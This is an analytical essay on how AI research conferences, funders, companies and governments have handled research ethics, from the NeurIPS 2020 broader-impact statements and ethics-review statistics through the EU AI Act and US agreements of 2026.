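Gabriel, who helped run the process, told Hutson that the statements he had read were usually much better than one would expect from "a purely technical audience". Hutson contrasts this impression with a workshop paper that, in his words, criticized frequent "failures of imagination".

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) takes the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. It sorts into themes the impact statements from 35 accepted papers that were online before the submission deadline of the NeurIPS AI Broader Impacts Workshop (2020). Some authors blamed any possible harm on malicious users or careless engineers. Some treated the adoption of their method as a benefit in itself, or used the statement as a sales pitch. One team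 accepted that its method might confuse engineers if it failed, but ruled out any bad consequences for society. Other statements were more thoughtful, including one whose authors worried about crowd-workers who label data by hand.

Boyarskaya and colleagues don't count how often each theme appears, so Hutson's word "frequent" goes a bit further than their evidence. They also offer the failure of imagination as a conjecture. An author who leaves out a harm may not have thought of it or may have seen no reason to mention it.

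A survey that Hutson also mentions gives some support to the second explanation. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) circulated an anonymous online questionnaire through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. They got 50 responses, 74 percent from people who had submitted a paper that year. Most of the submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and about 84 percent had no help beyond their co-authors. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how anyone would assess them. Under those conditions, spending a couple of hours seems reasonable.

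Respondents disagreed about the requirement. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", while some supporters valued being made to reflect. Asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the task, 56 percent said no and 44 percent said yes, a difference of about six people in this small group. The survey is useful for showing how some authors approached the task, but it can't show what the field thought, because respondents chose to take part and Abuhamad and Rheault didn't compare them with NeurIPS authors in general. It also didn't test whether anyone went on to do different research.

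Two larger studies looked at the statements themselves. In one, Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted a sample of 300 by theme. The most common themes were bias (24 percent of the sample), robustness and reliability (21 percent) and privacy (19 percent), followed by the environment and interpretability at 10 percent each and labor at 6 percent. Some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any. The counts give a good picture of which worries were familiar in 2020, but authors may have thought of themes they didn't mention, and the researchers didn't check whether the predicted harms were the right ones.

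*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers, which removes the sampling problem but leaves out rejected papers. The median statement was 138 words, and the shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. GPT-3 was the successor to the text generator OpenAI had released in stages. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, an arrangement few teams could afford.

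About 10 percent of the papers effectively opted out. Ashurst and colleagues judged some borderline cases by hand, and the figure would be 7 percent if they had counted none of those and 11 percent if they had counted all of them. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2 percent of papers on applications. This is roughly in line with the FAQ, and it's encouraging that three quarters of the theorists wrote something anyway. Computer vision, the field of several of the papers in Hutson's essay, did less well, with statements averaging 166 words, against 223 for language processing even without the GPT-3 paper.

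Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to see whether authors played down harms. The average statement had 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", and about twice as many words for strengths as for limitations. They call this a crude proxy, since an author who mentions a use in medicine may mean it as a benefit without using the listed words. The counts suggest that authors emphasized benefits more than harms, but they don't measure how seriously authors took the harms.

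If expectations were low, Gabriel may well have been right that the statements beat them. None of these studies followed researchers over time to see whether writing a statement changed what they worked on, which was the effect Hecht hoped for. Such a study would have been difficult because NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist the next year. The clearest evidence of change comes from the ethics reviews, where the chairs told seven teams to alter their papers.

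Asking researchers about risks earlier might help, but probably not by itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British funding experiment in which nanoscientists had to list their projects' risks in grant applications. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they felt "out of their depth". Applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines, but few of the NeurIPS authors in the survey did so.

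### Complaints about ideology and secrecy

Some researchers objected to the policy before anyone had written a statement. Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, predicted that it would trivialize important issues, and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors should have to write about their own impact. Redmon's announcement about leaving computer vision was a reply to Grosse. Deborah Raji told VentureBeat that leaving ethical questions to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". The two-word statements show that Grosse was right about some papers, though not most.

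The complaint in December was angrier. Hutson doesn't name the "outspoken professor emeritus" whom anonymous Twitter accounts praised for standing up to "the woke", but he appears to be Pedro Domingos, a retired computer scientist at the University of Washington. According to GeekWire, his tweet started the argument. Domingos called it "alarming" that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after ethics reviews. He asked how it would guard against ideological bias, and since when conferences policed ethics.

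Domingos expanded on this in The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020). He argued that learning algorithms are mathematical formulas with no knowledge of race or gender, and can no more be racist than $y = ax + b$ can. This argument fails for a trained system, because training sets $a$ and $b$ from data, which Domingos agreed can be biased, so the finished formula can be biased too. He argued more convincingly that correcting for bias can have drawbacks. A credit-scoring program that must approve equal numbers of women and men may turn down some qualified applicants, and people disagree about when that is acceptable. A conference that rejects work for reinforcing "unfair bias" has to decide what counts as unfair.

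Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that qualitative methods have their own rigor and that ethical assessments can generalize. The leaders of Domingos's former department wrote that potential harm doesn't necessarily cancel the value of research, but that nobody should be excused from considering it. They also objected to his use of the word "deranged". Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, called ethical consideration "absolutely essential" but found it hard to disagree with Domingos about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas.

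These replies make a good case for ethics reviews, but don't explain how NeurIPS would notice if its reviewers were biased. The hostility also complicates Gabriel's remark to Hutson that the majority reaction he found was "almost a sense of relief" that researchers could finally discuss these things. Hutson thought more people would probably have protested if they hadn't feared a backlash, and such people had little reason to confide in Gabriel, who ran the reviews.

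Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, raised a calmer version of the worry in *The Ethics Board* (Computational Complexity, 2021). He had himself proposed an ethics board for his own field in 2014, mainly to deal with plagiarism and disputes over credit. But without seeing the NeurIPS process, he couldn't tell what criteria had been used to reject the four papers. He thought biased data could be a legitimate reason to reject a paper, but not dislike of its question or result.

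NeurIPS had promised to publish the reviews of accepted papers, which left out the four disputed cases. Leaving them out was defensible, because naming the authors would have branded them as unethical, but the chairs could have described each problem without naming anyone. Because they didn't, outsiders could neither confirm nor dismiss Domingos's suspicion.

Clearer criteria would have helped only to a limited extent, because researchers disagreed about what was acceptable. Prunkl and colleagues give the example of a 2015 paper at SIGCOMM, a computer-networking conference. The research team had studied internet censorship by testing access to websites through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge or consent. After long debates, the program committee published the paper with a statement at the top flagging the ethical problem.

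### Sponsors and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

The ethics reviewers looked at papers, not at the conference's sponsors. The Chinese technology company Huawei was a platinum sponsor in 2020. During the week of the conference, the Washington Post reported that Huawei was thought to be working on a system with a "Uighur alarm" for the authorities. A NeurIPS spokesperson told Khari Johnson of VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2020) that a new committee would set rules for accepting sponsors, which the conference had lacked a year earlier.

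Companies also employ many of the authors. In Ashurst and colleagues' data, 39 percent of accepted papers had at least one author from industry, and more than 16 percent had one from Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. These employers can stop a paper before it reaches a conference. Hutson's essay quotes people from Google and DeepMind but omits a dispute at Google that many people at the 2020 conference were discussing.

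Timnit Gebru, who had argued with LeCun over bias that summer, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the start of December, when she left the company after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru says Google fired her, while the company insisted she had resigned, according to Fortune's *A.I. needs to get real and other takeaways from this year's NeurIPS* (2020). Academics at the conference were particularly disturbed that Google had forced her to withdraw the paper. Google employees called her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship", VentureBeat reported, and some researchers refused to review the company's papers until it resolved the grievances.

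Whether Gebru resigned or was fired matters a great deal for judging how Google treated her, but less for judging employers as reviewers of research. An employer can examine a project at the beginning and order people to stop, which NeurIPS couldn't do. But it also has products to protect, and its power to hold back a dangerous system also lets it suppress a warning about one. Outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done, because a company doesn't have to publish even a count of its rejections, as NeurIPS did.

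## Conference review, withheld research and regulation, 2021 to 2026

NeurIPS kept its ethics reviews after 2020 but replaced the broader-impact statement with a required checklist of questions on reproducibility, ethics and impact. The program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance on doing research responsibly and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The chairs put the questions in the paper template, hoping authors would think about them before finishing the work.

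Most of the questions are about whether the paper discloses something, such as its limitations or its code. An author could answer "no" to some of them without risking rejection, and the chairs planned to tell reviewers to reward authors who were frank about harms. This partly addresses Hullman's worry that a candid statement could get its author into trouble. But a discussion of social impact was now optional, and it counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

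Far fewer papers discussed societal impact in 2021 than in 2020. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 32.9 percent. In 2020, about 90 percent of accepted papers had an impact statement that did more than opt out. Most authors that year had apparently written about impact because they had to, though competition for space may also have contributed to the drop. The search could have missed discussions that used different phrases, but Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the papers it had not flagged and found none.

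They also read 231 of the statements closely. Only 11 percent proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five papers had carried one out. Some authors argued that their paper shared the problems of its whole subfield and added no new ones, and some ethics reviewers accepted this argument. One reviewer wrote that the possible misuse of a type of image generator wasn't unique to that type, and so shouldn't keep the paper out. This reasoning is fair to any single paper, but if every reviewer uses it, the conference never judges a line of research as a whole. Hanna's complaint about the voice-to-face work was that the whole line of research shouldn't exist.

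### How many papers reviewers flag

From 2021, the chairs tried to have every flagged paper read, not only those with strong technical reviews, because they wanted authors to learn from the process even if their papers were rejected. The table combines counts from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a NeurIPS post on the following two years (2023), and the NeurIPS *Fact Sheet* (2024).

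| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |

The 2025 fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers and 21,575 main-track submissions, but not the number of flagged papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) doesn't give that number either. The conference's 2026 handbook and call for ethics reviewers cover rules but don't report results.

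The 2022 row is also uncertain, because it uses counts that the next year's chairs labeled preliminary. Those chairs gave 362 flagged papers in the main track and 112 in the separate track for data sets and benchmarks. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), who ran the 2022 reviews, reported 419 and 81, a total of 500, in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. Neither group explains the difference.

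The 2023 chairs took that year's lower share of flagged papers as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In the main track, a change to the review form probably contributed to the fall. In 2022, reviewers had flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing any category of concern, and the ethics chairs found no apparent problem in 103 of them. The 2023 form required reviewers to name at least one area, which probably discouraged unfounded flags. The fall in the data-set track, from 25 to 11 percent, is harder to explain this way. But if a falling share means that researchers have become more careful, the rise to 5.5 percent in 2024 should mean that they became less careful, and nobody at NeurIPS drew that conclusion.

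### Whether two committees flag the same papers

These counts are useful only if reviewers flag the right papers. In 2021, NeurIPS sent each of 882 submissions to two independent committees to see how consistent its decisions were. Bengio and colleagues report that the original committees flagged 23 of these papers and the second committees flagged 22. Only three papers were in both groups.

If the flags had fallen at random, the expected number of papers in both groups would have been

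$$\frac{23 \times 22}{882} \approx 0.57.$$

An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so the reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. But their agreement was still poor. A paper flagged by its first committee had a 3 in 23 chance, or 13 percent, of being flagged by its second, compared with 2.5 percent for a paper picked at random. Because the numbers are small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 34 percent. Even at the top of that range, the second committee would usually not flag a paper the first had flagged, so whether a paper faced an ethics review depended largely on who read it.

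The specialists agreed with each other more often. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both found an issue about 39 percent of the time, neither did 35 percent of the time, and they split on the other 26 percent. Two people answering at random would have split about half the time. The ethics reviewers split more often, on roughly 35 percent of papers, over whether the authors had adequately acknowledged a problem. So the bigger weakness was at the earlier step, where ordinary reviewers decide which papers the specialists see. This supports Shilton's doubts about untrained reviewers, some of whom had flagged papers because they thought the results were badly presented.

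Reviewers also failed to flag some papers with ethical problems. The program chairs found them late in the 2021 process by searching the submissions for the names of data sets that their creators had withdrawn, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. The overlooked papers were the same kind of research that caused the protest in 2019. Luccioni and colleagues needed another keyword search in 2022. Such searches are crude because they find topics rather than harms, but they at least treat every paper the same way.

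### What happens to a flagged paper

Very few ethics flags lead to rejection. In 2021 NeurIPS attached ethical conditions to its acceptance of eight papers, and all eight met them. It rejected one main-track paper because the authors couldn't have made the necessary changes before the final deadline, and one paper from the data-set track partly for ethical reasons.

More often, ethics reviewers asked for extra text. Liu and colleagues analyzed the 96 public ethics reviews and found that two thirds recommended adding something, while 6 percent recommended removing something. One reviewer, for example, suggested dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Authors who replied always agreed to at least some of the suggestions that applied to them. But the sample is skewed toward accepted papers, because NeurIPS kept the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers private.

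The arrangement was much the same in 2026. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) explains that they advise the program committee, which alone decides and may "in rare situations" reject a paper for gross violations of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. In earlier cases, it had invited authors to revise and resubmit their work.

The Code, which NeurIPS drafted in 2022 and adopted the next year, is a bigger change. The 2026 handbook from NeurIPS (2026) includes these rules among others:

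- The conference does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.
- Nobody should use surveillance to predict gender, race, sexuality or other protected characteristics.
- Researchers who build a data set from real people should get their explicit consent or explain why they couldn't.

NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication if it discovers a violation later. The written rules partly address the concern of Fortnow, who couldn't tell what criteria the conference had used in 2020.

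It's less clear how the rules would have applied to the papers in Hutson's essay. The weapons rule depends on a project's primary goal, so it wouldn't have covered a general object detector like Redmon's. The model for telling Uyghur and Tibetan faces apart appears to violate the surveillance rule, if reviewers count a study of student photographs as surveillance. The voice-to-face researchers could have answered that they weren't watching anybody. Somebody would also have had to flag these papers first.

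### Conferences on language and security, and review before funding

The main conferences on language software took up some of the same ideas. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. The association's North American conference, NAACL, ran an ethics review in 2021 with 38 reviewers from 22 countries, none of whom read papers from the country where they worked. According to the ethics chairs (NAACL, 2021), ordinary reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8 percent, nearly three times the NeurIPS share that year. The chairs discarded flags that seemed mistaken and sent 113 papers from three tracks to the ethics reviewers. For the 30 that still had a good chance of acceptance, the chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting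 four.

NAACL's program chairs, who made the final decisions, report in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that they accepted seven papers conditionally, one of which failed. They found the process valuable but very hard to carry out well, and argued that most ethics review should happen before submission, while the study can still be redone, through IRBs and university legal departments.

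This is right about the timing, and the ethics chairs made a similar point about data that researchers had collected in violation of people's privacy. But IRBs see few AI projects, and US rules keep them from weighing most of what happens when others use a published result. The program chairs wanted AI researchers to educate IRBs about AI's effects on society, but education wouldn't change those rules. Their proposal would probably work well for consent and the treatment of crowd-workers, but badly for a paper with acceptable methods and an objectionable purpose.

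By 2024 the ACL's main conference was sorting ethics flags by hand. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) records 391 flagged papers, of which the ethics chairs thought 75 needed a full review. Reviewers recommended rejecting four and found major issues in 26 or 27 (the report gives both numbers). Under the association's system, authors get reviews before deciding whether to enter a paper for a particular conference. Authors entered 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues but only seven of the 26 with major ones, and the conference accepted three of those seven. Authors entered one of the four papers recommended for rejection, and the conference rejected it. Weak technical reviews may explain why authors did not enter some of the papers. But authors who get a bad ethics review can also take the paper elsewhere, and a conference cannot stop them.

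Applicants to one of Stanford's large AI grant programs don't receive any money until they have completed an Ethics and Society Review. A funder can delay a project this way before it begins, but only if the researchers need its money. Applicants describe the project's risks to society and how they will reduce them, and a faculty panel from several disciplines works through the answers with them. Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year in *Ethics and society review* (2021). All the researchers who responded were willing to use the process again, and 58 percent felt that it had influenced the design of their project. These are researchers' own impressions, and there were so few respondents that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. Still, no study of the NeurIPS statements found a comparable effect. The panel's replies may explain the difference, since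 the British nanoscientists who only had to list risks in their applications mostly listed trivial ones. Luccioni and colleagues report that Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind all cited the NeurIPS reviews as an impetus for their own.

Computer-security conferences have gone furthest in enforcing disclosure. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied the field's four leading conferences through 99 calls for papers and 20 interviews. Two of the conferences set up research-ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees linked this partly to a scandal in 2021, when one conference accepted a paper whose authors had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without asking its developers. A third conference now has a committee. Members can question authors during review but, as at NeurIPS, they only make recommendations.

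One of the four, USENIX Security, made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20 percent in the first cycle, mainly because papers lacked the section. NeurIPS, by contrast, rejected no papers for leaving out the impact statement in 2020. USENIX showed that organizers can enforce such a rule if they accept that many people will object. It is less clear whether the rule makes researchers think harder about ethics. Several interviewees warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, with authors getting language models to write their ethics sections.

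### Cryptographic attacks that two companies kept back

Researchers and companies can stop their own results from spreading more easily than a conference can, because they can decide not to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld mathematical results in this way on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they didn't name the affected algorithms and won't publish their methods.

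Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with one of its models, one on a newer digital signature scheme and one on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The different treatment of the two cases fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that publication helps defenders when they can adopt a fix quickly. For the withheld attack, a fix exists in newer standards based on different mathematics, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace it in their own systems. Announcing the danger without the method gave people a reason to hurry while making the attack harder to copy. Shilton had suggested a similar approach to researchers who want to sound a warning.

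This seems a good decision, but it's an unusually easy case because the harm is specific and hardly anyone would defend the attack's intended use. The secrecy may not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third could too. They acknowledge in the statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The secrecy also leaves independent cryptographers unable to judge how serious the weaknesses are or whether withholding the details was justified, a problem that outsiders also had with Gebru's paper at Google.

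### European law and American agreements

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers some of the technology in Hutson's essay. It prohibits selling, deploying or using a system that categorizes individuals from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not cover the labeling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data sets, or some categorizing in law enforcement.

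Article 2 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A European company therefore couldn't sell Kosinski and Wang's classifier as a way to find out who is gay, but the two could have built it and published the study in Europe without breaking this law. In regulating deployed products, the Act is closer to LeCun's position than to Raji's. It protects Europeans from some uses of such research but does little for people in other countries whose governments read the same papers.

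The American measures of 2026 concern a few companies' most powerful models, and most are formally voluntary. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used binding export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. That seems fair, since companies have a strong reason to cooperate after seeing a competitor forced to withdraw its best products for weeks.

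*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The deadlines are part of an accord between the companies and the Trump administration. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". Kearns and Roth had wanted regulators to run their own experiments on companies' systems, but under the accord the companies hire their own auditors, and no law requires them to keep doing so.
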